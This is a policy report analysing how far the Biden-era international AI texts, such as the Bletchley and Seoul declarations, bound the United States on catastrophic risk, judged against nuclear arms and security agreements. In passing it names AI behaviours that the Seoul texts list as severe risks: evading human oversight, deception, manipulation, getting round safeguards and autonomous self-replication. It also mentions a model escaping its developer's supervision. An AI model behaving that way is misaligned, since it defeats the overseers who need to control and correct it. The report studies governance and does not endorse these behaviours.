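# How much the Biden administration's international AI agreements committed the United States to on catastrophic risk

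## The question, the agreements and how to measure a commitment

Between February 2023 and November 2024 the United States, then under President Joe Biden, led or joined about ten international texts on artificial intelligence (AI). They include declarations from two AI safety summits, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, a resolution of the UN General Assembly, a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, and a treaty of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. The dispute is over whether any of them committed the United States to do something definite about the worst dangers from the most capable AI systems. The opposing view is that they mostly recorded support for voluntary measures and for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase broad enough to include privacy, bias and reliability. Shortly after the first summit, *UK AI Summit Debrief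 Part 2*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the Bletchley Declaration "a statement of intent". It also reported one policymaker's belief that binding international rules were unlikely any time soon, and that the G7 code was meant to provide a common language for more ambitious proposals later.

How sharply US policy on AI safety changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 depends on what the United States had committed to before. Many observers describe the change as a sharp reversal. If the United States had promised other governments that it would test dangerous models, or stop their release past some level of risk, then abandoning the promise was a large change and a breach of faith. If it had only welcomed the idea that somebody should do so, a new administration could drop the language without breaking any commitment. In a middle case, the texts required little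 but officials did a good deal of work under them, and the loss would be almost entirely in that work.

### The terms and the texts

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. A general-purpose model can write code, draft letters and answer chemistry questions, unlike one built only to read X-rays. Because the definition changes with the technology, a promise about frontier AI applies to each new generation of models, even though the models that met the definition in November 2023 have long since stopped meeting it.

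Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, mainly through biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack or through loss of human control over a system. A hiring program that discriminates against thousands of applicants does serious harm, but it is not a catastrophic risk in this sense. The Seoul documents use the term "severe risk", and their government text gives as examples AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. These examples overlap closely with catastrophic risk, so a clause on severe risks of this kind counts as a clause on catastrophic risk.

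In this report, a commitment is a statement that a named party will do a specified thing. It may be legally binding or voluntary, which means only that no one can enforce it in law. An endorsement recognises, welcomes or encourages something without saying who will do what. Governments use "commitment" much more loosely. For example, the UK Government issued a press release at the end of the Seoul summit titled *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but "deepen work" has no defined point of completion.

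The main texts, in order of date, are these. For the treaty, the date is that of the US signature.

| Date | Forum and text | US role |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | Military AI summit, The Hague: political declaration on responsible military use of AI | Led |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process: guiding principles and code of conduct for AI developers | Joined |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park: Bletchley Declaration | Joined |
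| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley leaders' session: chair's statement on safety testing | Joined |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly: resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Led |
| 21 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, leaders: Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent on AI safety science | Joined |
| 22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, ministers: Seoul Ministerial Statement | Joined |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe: framework convention on AI and human rights | Joined |
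| 16 November 2024 | US–China leaders' meeting, Lima: statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Led, jointly with China |
| 20–21 November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, San Francisco: founding meeting | Led |

The signatories changed from one text to the next, even within a single summit. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministerial statement a day later. The UK Government's chair's statement (2023) from the leaders' session at Bletchley also lists companies among the participants, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because the parties varied, readers need to check who made each promise.

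### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists and lawyers have a standard way to sort international agreements by how closely they resemble law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three dimensions: obligation, precision and delegation. Each is a matter of degree.

Obligation means that a rule legally binds a state, so the general rules and procedures of international law apply to its conduct. If the state breaks the rule, injured states can demand reparation or take proportionate countermeasures. Under a non-binding text, they can complain and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim. Obligation varies by degree. The strongest form is an unconditional duty, followed by duties with escape clauses, and then by duties merely to try, such as the requirement in the International Monetary Fund's articles that members "endeavor"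 to adopt certain policies. Recommendations are weaker still, and the weakest texts are those whose parties expressly deny any intent to be bound.

A rule is precise if it defines unambiguously the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Precision matters more in agreements between states than in domestic law, because a domestic court can settle the meaning of a vague statute over time, whereas states that sign an imprecise agreement mostly interpret it themselves, in their own favor. Some clauses are so general that nobody could tell whether a state had complied. Abbott and colleagues cite a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement in which the parties undertook to "provide for high labor standards".

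Delegation means that states give third parties authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and sometimes to make further rules. It ranges from weak, such as a forum where diplomats meet to talk, to strong, such as a court with binding jurisdiction.

The three vary independently. The Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 East–West accord, was expressly non-binding but fairly precise. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but its main promises were so general that they were little more than exhortation. A treaty can therefore commit a government to less than a declaration does, and one of the AI texts is a treaty. The ozone case also supports the defence of the AI texts as first steps, because the precise and elaborate Montreal Protocol followed the vague convention after only two years. But most vague texts are not followed by a precise agreement,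 and the defence holds only for those that are.

Abbott and colleagues chose not to include in their scheme what a rule is about or whether anyone obeys it. They also warn that a precise rule is not always a demanding one. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour doesn't slow a driver who would have gone at 50, whereas an instruction to drive slowly might bring him down to 40.

### Five questions for any clause

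The scheme can be applied to the AI texts as a test with five questions. The first covers subject matter, which the three dimensions leave out.

1. Does the clause name a catastrophic risk? "Biological weapons" or "loss of control" passes, while "risks" or "potential harms" does not, since either could refer to biased software.
2. Who must act? "The United States" is an answer, and so is "each Party". "All relevant actors" is not. If the answer is a company, the promise belongs to the company, even when governments wrote the page it stands on.
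3. How strong is the verb? "Shall" marks a legal duty and "will" or "commit to" a promise. "Endeavour to" and "seek to" promise an attempt. "Recognise", "welcome" and "encourage" promise nothing.
4. Is there a specified result or date? There should be some state of affairs that a stranger could look at and call done or not done.
5. Who checks? This is wider than delegation in the strict sense. Inspection by the other party counts, and so does a published report that outsiders can compare with the promise.

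A clause is a commitment if it names an actor, uses a verb that expresses a promise and specifies what the actor will do. The answer to the first question then shows whether the commitment bears on catastrophic risk, and the answer to the fifth shows whether anyone would notice if it lapsed. Whether the commitment is legally binding depends separately on whether the text is a treaty or takes another form.

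### Two benchmarks from nuclear policy

Two agreements from outside AI show how the test works. President Barack Obama signed one in Prague on April 8, 2010, and on April 12 he opened the Washington summit that produced the other.

The Prague agreement was New START, the arms control treaty between the United States and Russia. The five questions can be answered almost line by line from its text, which the U.S. Department of State issued as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010). The danger is nuclear war, and the object of the rule is the weapon. The actor is "each Party", and the verb is "shall". The required result is a limit of 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, all to be met within seven years of entry into force. Each side could inspect the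 other's missile, submarine and air bases to confirm the numbers declared there, and each undertook not to interfere with the other's satellites or other means of remote monitoring. A joint commission dealt with ambiguities. No court or outside agency had a role, and for the same reason Abbott and colleagues rate the earlier US–Soviet arms treaties low on delegation, though high on obligation and precision.

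Even a text this exact left the parties some leeway. Under the counting rules a deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many, so a country could comply with the limit of 1,550 while actually having more. Either party could also withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it was the sole judge of that.

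Legal force did not guarantee compliance either. The two governments extended New START for five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its part in the inspections after it began its full-scale war on Ukraine, The Kyiv Independent reports in *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Reuters reports in *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* that Vladimir Putin had earlier proposed that both countries keep to its main provisions for another year, and that Trump made no formal response. If Trump had agreed, the limits would have been as precise as before, but voluntary.

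The Washington meeting was the first of four Nuclear Security Summits, held between 2010 and 2016 to keep nuclear material out of the hands of terrorists. Nothing agreed there was binding. The White House's *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* describes itself as "a political commitment" that states would carry out "on a voluntary basis". The hosts encouraged each leader to bring a national pledge, which diplomats called a "house gift". Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, link this method to scepticism in Washington about international treaties, which had led the Obama administration to look for other ways to get collective action.

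The White House's *Highlights of the National Commitments made at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) records in one line Ukraine's pledge to remove all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, by the next summit, and half of it by the end of the year. The pledge is definite enough to check against the shipping figures in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2012). One shipment in May 2010 and three in December removed 107 of an eventual 234 kilograms, or about 46 percent, so Ukraine just missed the halfway mark. The last 128 kilograms left in time for the Seoul summit of March 2012, so Ukraine met the main deadline. (The figures don't add up exactly because they are rounded.) On the five questions, the pledge comes close to New START, because it named a dangerous material, an actor, a result and two dates, and lacked only legal force and a formal inspector.

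Other pledges on the same list were less precise. Australia was "moving toward" ratifying a convention on nuclear terrorism, and Kazakhstan, alongside a firm promise to convert a research reactor, was "considering" a training centre. None of these pledges had legal force. Ukraine's differed from Australia's only in its precision, which is why "voluntary" and "vague" should be treated as separate criticisms. Calling the AI texts voluntary is a point about enforcement and does not settle whether they contained promises.

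Checks on states' pledges at the summits were improvised. States rejected a common reporting template and at first resisted reporting on non-binding pledges at all, though more than 90 percent of participants published progress reports in 2012 and 2014. Private organisations tracked progress using these reports, press releases and news coverage. The Arms Control Association found in *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* (2018) that 53 states had made national commitments and that the process had led to more than 935 actions, including the removal of all weapons-usable material from eight countries. The Association favours this approach and its total mixes large steps with small ones, so the removals from those eight countries are harder to dismiss than the total.

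### What each kind of evidence can show

The wording of a text shows what a government was willing to endorse, and it sets the standard for judging everything else. Abbott and colleagues treat imprecision in treaties as generally a deliberate choice made for political reasons, so it is fair to read "encourage" as a decision not to write "will". Wording cannot show whether anyone acted on the text, and officials may have worked hard even where the text was weak.

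Conduct fills that gap, but it doesn't show why a government acted. At the nuclear summits, leaders could present as house gifts things that their countries had already done. The 2010 list credits Chile with removing its highly enriched uranium in March, a month before the summit. Counting such actions raises the rate of fulfilment without showing that a promise changed anything. The rate also depends on when the pledges are counted. Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, found about 80 percent of the 2010 pledges complete in February 2012, whereas Cann, Davenport and Parker put the figure at more than 90 percent by the summit the following month. Part of the difference may be work that states finished just before the deadline. For the AI agreements, the useful evidence is conduct that a government probably would not have undertaken otherwise, or that it timed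 and shaped to fit the text.

Domestic law and funding indicate whether a government had the means to keep a commitment, and whether those means would last after the officials who made it left office. The pledge to remove Ukraine's uranium was carried out because the United States supplied replacement fuel and agreed to provide a research facility, and Britain shared the cost of the removals. A promise with no budget or statutory authority depends on the goodwill of whoever is in office. But a legislature can fund an agency for purely domestic reasons, and officials can leave a legal power unused, so law and funding are evidence of capacity more than of intent.

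Comparing practice before and after a change of government is the nearest thing to an experiment. If a new administration can end a practice without breaching anything or facing a penalty, the international text was not what kept the practice going. The comparison is rough, because technology and events also change, and a practice may survive only because the new administration likes it. The end of a practice is evidence of a broken promise only if someone had promised to continue it. New START's limits, for example, outlasted three changes of US president and lapsed in 2026 because the treaty had run its full term.

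## What the Bletchley and Seoul texts say about catastrophic risk

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024 became much more specific about the dangers of frontier AI. At Bletchley they wrote of "catastrophic" harm and of their concern about biotechnology. In Seoul they described models that could help non-state groups make biological weapons, or that could copy themselves without human permission. But the wording about what governments would do hardly changed. They resolved to cooperate, recognised that they had a role and planned further work. They set themselves a joint task on severe risk, with a date, in only one paragraph of the five texts.

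### The Bletchley Declaration

The Declaration, as published on the UK Government's website, starts with everyday uses of AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and the problems of fairness, bias and privacy that come with them. In the fourth paragraph, the signatories turn to frontier AI, where they see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They say this harm could come from deliberate misuse or from models behaving in ways their makers did not intend, which they call "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also about disinformation.

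In the next sentence, the governments affirm that "deepening our understanding" of these risks, and of ways to address them, is "especially urgent". Their first response to a possible catastrophe was therefore to study it, which was easy to defend in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, wrote on the day of the declaration that methods for evaluating powerful models were still far from robust enough to anticipate harms. But a promise to study a danger does not specify what anyone must do if the study confirms it.

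The strongest verb in the Declaration is "resolve", which appears four times. The signatories resolve to work together for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", without naming a particular danger. They also resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, and to keep up a global dialogue while continuing that research. The only verb of action is in the passage on frontier risks, and it is qualified. Countries will cooperate "to identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide what is appropriate.

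The Declaration comes closest to a commitment where its signatories "resolve" to support the research network. "Resolve" expresses a promise, and a government can visibly support a network, so a generous reader could count the clause as a commitment. But the Declaration gives the network no members, budget or date, and a single research grant would arguably have satisfied the clause.

The Bletchley Declaration gives its signatories even more room on national policy. Their agenda includes "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", but they recognise that "approaches may differ based on national circumstances". A government that licensed frontier models and one that did not regulate them could both claim to comply. The Declaration places the heaviest responsibility on developers, who have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of unusually powerful systems,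 but the governments only "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about how they measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The only date it gives is for the signatories' next meeting, which they look forward to holding in 2024.

Press accounts of the Declaration varied in accuracy. The UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) called it a "world-first agreement", but mostly described its content correctly, as a shared understanding of opportunities and risks. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, called the signatures an achievement but the text "light on details", with no proposal for regulating AI development. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* described the Declaration as "committing nations to tackle the biggest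 threats" from AI, which is much stronger than the text's resolution to cooperate.

### The statement on safety testing

A smaller group met the next day to discuss pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's statement from that meeting, the host's record of what it concluded. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The participants acknowledge that new models should be rigorously assessed "before and after they are deployed". Governments recognise "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed within their countries.

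That clause mattered mainly for the United States, because eight of the ten companies present were American. But it only recognised a role, which is an endorsement rather than a commitment. The evaluations also have to accord with "locally applicable legal frameworks", so the clause gave a country without a law on testing no reason to pass one.

The funding clause stops short of a promise. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing", so any government with a tight budget or an unwilling legislature can cite its circumstances for not investing. The clause on sharing results is looser still, because it puts even the planning in the future. Governments "will plan to collaborate" and to share the outcomes of evaluations with countries where the model will be in use, provided that they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The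 planned collaboration also covers best practices, exchanges of staff, joint research and, "in due course", shared standards.

The United Kingdom accepted a firmer undertaking. The statement sets a first milestone for the AI Safety Institute that the UK had launched, which was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. This specifies an actor, a result and an approximate date, so the drafters could evidently write a precise undertaking when a government wanted to give one. The statement has no equivalent for the United States, although the participants welcomed "new and existing initiatives" by those present.

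The statement is also less direct about the danger than the Declaration. It repeatedly uses the phrase "critical national security, safety and societal risks". National security risks plausibly include biological and cyber attacks, and the statement refers back to the Declaration, but it doesn't mention any weapon or loss of control.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) called the outcome "a landmark agreement" and said that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. The accompanying UK Government press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, quoted him calling it "historic" but later described the investment in testing as "a shared ambition", which matches the text better.

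News outlets followed the speech more than the statement. Axios headlined its article *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, but reported that nobody knew which models would be tested or when. It also attributed the agreement to 27 governments, and named China and India among the countries that had come together to test models, though the statement lists neither. Quartz described "a deal to vet tech firms' AI models", but vetting normally includes the power to refuse, and the statement gave no government any power to delay a release.

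China accepted the general text at Bletchley, the Declaration, but did not join the agreement on testing. Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, signed the Declaration on the first day. According to a Reuters report in Rappler, China was not present on the second day and did not sign the testing agreement. However, Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, write that Wu did attend closed meetings of government leaders that day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time.

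### The leaders' texts at Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the same ten countries and the European Union agreed to two more texts. The Seoul Declaration, as reproduced by the Australian Government, names no catastrophic risk. It refers to "the broad range of risks from AI" and to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and it also covers cultural diversity and sustainable infrastructure. In it, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create AI safety institutes and "strive to promote cooperation on safety research". They write "we will" only once, when they promise to include a wide range of people in conversations about AI governance.

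The leaders also "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about dangerous models that 16 companies made the same day. Noting a document is about the weakest response a government can give it. The leaders used a warmer word in the next paragraph, where they "welcome" their own Statement of Intent on AI safety science.

In the Statement of Intent, the leaders express a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering common international scientific understanding", which does not commit their governments to complete any particular piece of work. The steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate", and monitoring harms and safety incidents. The leaders have a "shared ambition" to develop an international network of institutes, but they set no date. They also intend to "report progress", which is the closest any of the five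 texts comes to a check, but they do not specify who would report or to whom.

Two days later the British technology minister Saqib Bhatti told the House of Commons that participants in the network "will share information about models" and "will also monitor and share information" about harms and incidents, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a copy of the official record. He went further than the leaders, who had written only that their steps might include those things.

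### The ministers' text at Seoul

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May covers catastrophic risk in more detail than the Bletchley text. In paragraph 1.3 the ministers recognise that a model could create severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This wording is specific enough to guide a tester. "Meaningfully assist" implies comparing what a group could do with and without the model, and "non-state actors" excludes governments' use of AI in their own weapons programmes. Cyberattacks and nuclear weapons do not appear by name.

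The ministers then "affirm the continuing importance of acting consistently with relevant international law", and cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. All three are binding, which makes this the most law-like passage in the five texts, but it adds no new duty because the ministers refer only to obligations each state already had.

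Paragraph 1.4 covers loss of control. The ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a model able or inclined to "evade human oversight". Their examples are getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a system copies itself to other computers and adjusts to keep running without a person's approval. They "note the importance of gathering further empirical data" and "acknowledge the necessity of preventing" misuse or misalignment, including by working with developers on safeguards. Preventing misalignment would be a huge task, and the ministers only acknowledge that it is necessary.

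The wording on external testing weakened slightly between Bletchley and Seoul. At Bletchley, ten governments recognised an increasing role in "seeing that" evaluations took place. At Seoul, 27 governments recognised an increasing role in "promoting" credible external evaluations, and only where models could pose severe risks (paragraph 1.2). The verb may be softer because the larger group included many countries with no frontier developer. The plan to share test data in paragraph 1.6 is also qualified by "as appropriate".

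The Ministerial Statement uses the phrase "we are committed" four times, always in the parts on innovation and inclusivity. The ministers are committed to easier access to AI resources for small firms and researchers, to making those resources more available, to AI education, and to "supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies". In the paragraphs on safety, they recognise, acknowledge, affirm, encourage, aim and plan. The four commitments are not very precise, so the contrast does not prove much about what governments would go on to do. It does show that the ministers chose weaker verbs for safety and made a stronger statement about advancing AI than about containing it.

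### Paragraph W3 as a promise

Paragraph W3 of the Ministerial Statement, under "Way forward", is the nearest thing in these texts to a government deliverable on catastrophic risk. In its opening sentence, the ministers only acknowledge that the science needs more data and that governments need to turn their understanding into "proactive measures" on capabilities that could result in severe risks.

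The promise is in what follows, and it concerns thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a developer or government must act. A finished threshold might specify, for example, how far a model could raise an untrained person's chances of producing a known pathogen before stronger safeguards became necessary. The ministers describe a route towards thresholds of this kind:

1. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics.
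2. Together they would identify the levels at which risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and define the capabilities that could create it.
3. From this work they have "the ambition of developing proposals".
4. The proposals would be ready "for consideration" before the AI Action Summit, which France was to host in early 2025.

Governments would still have had to agree on a proposal and then decide what a developer must do on reaching the threshold, and the ministers did not promise to do either.

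W3 does better on the five questions than anything else in the Bletchley or Seoul texts. It concerns severe risk, which paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 tie to weapons and loss of control. Its actor is "we", but that means 27 countries and the European Union acting together without a lead, so each could wait for the others. It has a date, and an outsider could check whether proposals existed by then. The verb is its weak point, because a government that produced nothing could truthfully say that it had planned to and that proposals had only ever been an ambition. W3 also doesn't name anyone to collect the proposals or to report if there are none. Ukraine's 2010 uranium pledge was just as voluntary but far more definite.

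This drafting can reasonably be defended. In May 2024 nobody had a settled way to measure how much a model helps with a weapon, and a promise to agree thresholds within nine months might have produced arbitrary ones. Producing a draft by a set date was a sensible first task for such a group. But this defence holds only if the governments then worked on the draft.

The phrase "absent appropriate mitigations" also limits what a W3 threshold would mean. The threshold marks the point at which a model needs safeguards because it would be dangerous without them. By the paragraph's logic, a developer could still release a model past that point if the safeguards were good enough. Even if governments had agreed on a W3 threshold, it would not by itself have banned models that passed it.

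### How announcements enlarged W3

The UK Government's press release of the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". This turned a plan to collaborate on identifying thresholds into an agreement to develop them. It also added the word "shared", which is not in W3. Shared thresholds are a fair inference from joint work, but governments could have studied the question together and then set different national levels. One paragraph later, the release correctly described the goal as "the ambition of developing proposals", so a careful reader could have noticed the difference without opening the Statement.

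The notes at the foot of the release also strengthen the ministers' wording. According to the notes, countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards", but the ministers had only acknowledged that it was necessary to prevent misuse, including through such work. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, said that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Bhatti told the Commons that "Countries agreed to set thresholds", leaving out the references to planning and ambition.

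Press reports made the governments' plan sound firmer than it was. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) called the plan a commitment, and The Independent reported that countries would develop "an internationally recognised threshold". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said in its headline that 27 nations and the EU were "to set red lines on AI risk". In the article, the phrase "red lines" comes from Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who was commenting on the companies' commitments. The companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, so the headline credited governments with a limit that companies had accepted. The article also said that the ministers' statement "lacked specificity".

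Other accounts were closer to the text. The law firm Freshfields told its clients that the governments had "set the ambition to develop shared risk thresholds". An Associated Press report in The Star, *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), described a pledge to cooperate against threats from advanced AI, which roughly matches what the ministers signed.

Most of these exaggerations came from the British hosts or the press, so they are poor evidence of what the Biden administration thought it had accepted. They still matter because anyone who remembers Seoul as the summit where countries agreed on red lines will think the United States later abandoned more than it had promised.

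The United States signed the Seoul ministers' statement, but China, the other leading AI power, took part in the discussions without signing. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, also did not sign, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

### What American officials said they were agreeing to

Vice President Kamala Harris set out the American position at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the Bletchley summit (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She began with the dangers that the summit's hosts were concerned about: cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said that people often called these existential threats because they could endanger humanity itself, and that they demanded global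 action.

She then applied the word "existential" more broadly. When a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She suggested that mass disinformation could be existential for democracy. She concluded that a definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

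Harris did not play down catastrophic risk, and the harms she added were real and already happening. Axios reported that civil society groups at Bletchley were asking for the same emphasis. But if "AI safety" covers wrongful arrest as well as biological weapons, a government can keep a promise to work on it without addressing biological weapons. Her wider definition therefore makes the first of the five questions more important in reading American commitments.

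After the summit, Harris (2023) said in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* that part of the American role there had been "to require" some appreciation of "the full spectrum of risks". Six months later, the ministers used nearly the same phrase in paragraph 1.1 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which calls it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". The wording is consistent with Harris's position, though it doesn't prove who drafted the paragraph.

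Harris did not point to anything that the Declaration required of the United States in either appearance. She told reporters that the allies had made "a commitment" based on a recognition that the issue needed global action, but she did not name any specific action. The firm measures in her London speech were domestic, including an executive order that would require developers to submit safety test results to the government and a new US AI Safety Institute. The only sum of money she mentioned, $200 million, came from ten philanthropies. She intended American policies to "serve as a model for global policy". *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, an ITPro article, argued that the United States had used the summit to promote its own institute.

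Gina Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, focused more on frontier AI. She said the meeting was meant to address "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI", both from misuse and from systems that may not operate as people intend. She announced that the new U.S. institute would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and would test for known and emerging risks. She also made a commitment in the strict sense, that the United States would set up a formal partnership between its new institute and the British one.

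This promise specified who would act and what they would do, so anyone could later check whether an agreement had been signed. The two governments signed one the following spring. At the ceremony, Raimondo called the memorandum "the culmination of that commitment" (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). The most definite American promise at Bletchley was therefore made in a cabinet member's speech and concerned a partnership between two offices. It was relevant to catastrophic risk through the work those offices would do, which it did not define.

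Sunak also said that every country present had "committed to nominate experts" to a panel for a scientific report on frontier AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead. This promise was also specific and easy to check, but the Declaration does not contain it either. By May 2024, according to Bhatti, the report had an advisory panel from 30 nations, and an interim version had been published.

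Raimondo also compared AI with the nuclear age, when "superpowers came together to cooperate and formulate global mechanisms of assurance". The Bletchley texts created no such mechanism, and she did not claim they had. She said AI "will require", among other things, a commitment from every country to prevent misuse.

As the Seoul summit opened, the U.S. Department of Commerce again announced work by institutes. Its *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set out plans for the US institute to test advanced models and write guidelines, for a global network of similar bodies, and for a meeting in the San Francisco area later that year. It does not mention thresholds, but this omission has limited significance because the department issued the document the day before ministers agreed W3. The plan for the meeting specified a host, a place and a year, which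 made it a clearer promise than the "shared ambition" for a network that leaders, including the American one, endorsed on the day the document was released.

### Whether naming a risk is itself substance

Defenders of the summits can answer that the risks the texts name matter more than the verbs. Before Bletchley, no international statement had presented the loss of human control over AI to so many governments as a policy problem. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* judges that after the Declaration AI safety was "firmly entrenched as a top AI policy concern". Naming these risks has practical effects, because officials build institutions around the problems their leaders have named, and a testing body knows where to start if it is told to check whether AI helps with biological weapons. The Seoul text supports this argument because it is more specific than Bletchley's. "Biotechnology" became assistance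 to non-state actors with particular kinds of weapon, and "issues of control" became a list of behaviours that evaluators could design tests for.

Naming a risk at Bletchley also gave the Seoul hosts a reason to ask what had happened since. According to the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a few participants in the leaders' session were due to report on how they were "fulfilling the commitments made at" Bletchley. This put only mild pressure on those few participants.

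The objection is that an agenda binds no one, and that this one may have been easy to agree on. Hall and Ray, who thought the summit gave too much attention to catastrophic risk, suggested that "nebulous long-term risks" may bring 27 countries together more easily than disputes over copyright or election disinformation. If so, the long list of signatures partly reflects how little each government had to give up. Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the Declaration and found China's signature heartening, but he expected the real test to be cooperation on "the concrete governance steps that need to follow".

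Whether the United States promised to do anything about catastrophic risk depends on the verbs in the texts, not on the texts' influence. Their defenders are right that they were influential. Seoul's sharper language is hard to explain without Bletchley, and governments find it more awkward to ignore a danger they have described in public.

By that standard, none of the five texts contains a firm American commitment on catastrophic risk beyond cooperation and support for research. W3 comes closest to going further, but its verb is too weak to meet the standard. The table's verb column gives the strongest wording that governments attached to frontier or severe risk, or to AI safety where the text names no such risk.

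| Text | Names a catastrophic risk? | Who must act? | Strongest verb | Result or date? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes: "catastrophic" harm, with cybersecurity, biotechnology and control | The signatories jointly | "Resolve" to cooperate and support research | A further meeting in 2024 | No one |
| Statement on safety testing | In part: "national security, safety and societal risks" | Governments, with the UK singled out | "Plan" to invest; "will plan" to share results | For the UK institute only: evaluations ready for the next models | No one |
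| Seoul Declaration | No | The leaders jointly | "Support" institutes; "strive" to cooperate | None | No one |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | No | The leaders jointly | "Intend" to coordinate | A network, with no date | The governments themselves, through an intention to "report progress" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes: chemical and biological weapons, evasion of oversight, autonomous replication | The ministers jointly | "Plan" to identify thresholds | Proposals before the French summit, as an "ambition" | No one |

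## What the UN, G7 and Council of Europe texts say

Outside the AI safety summits, the United States backed three main texts on civilian AI: a UN resolution, a G7 code and a Council of Europe treaty. The resolution doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and the treaty's duties concern human rights. The G7 code names more kinds of weapon than any summit text, but leaves companies to deal with the weapons risks. It also contains the only firm commitment by governments in the three texts that bears on catastrophic risk, which is to propose ways to monitor companies.

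### The General Assembly resolution

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI, without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and Mishra reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that more than 120 other countries backed the text. The resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers only AI "in the non-military domain". Its eight pages do not contain the words "catastrophic", "frontier", "biological" or "control".

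A commercial chatbot that helps a terrorist grow a pathogen and a company's model that escapes its developer's supervision are both civilian systems, so the non-military scope does not explain why these risks are absent.

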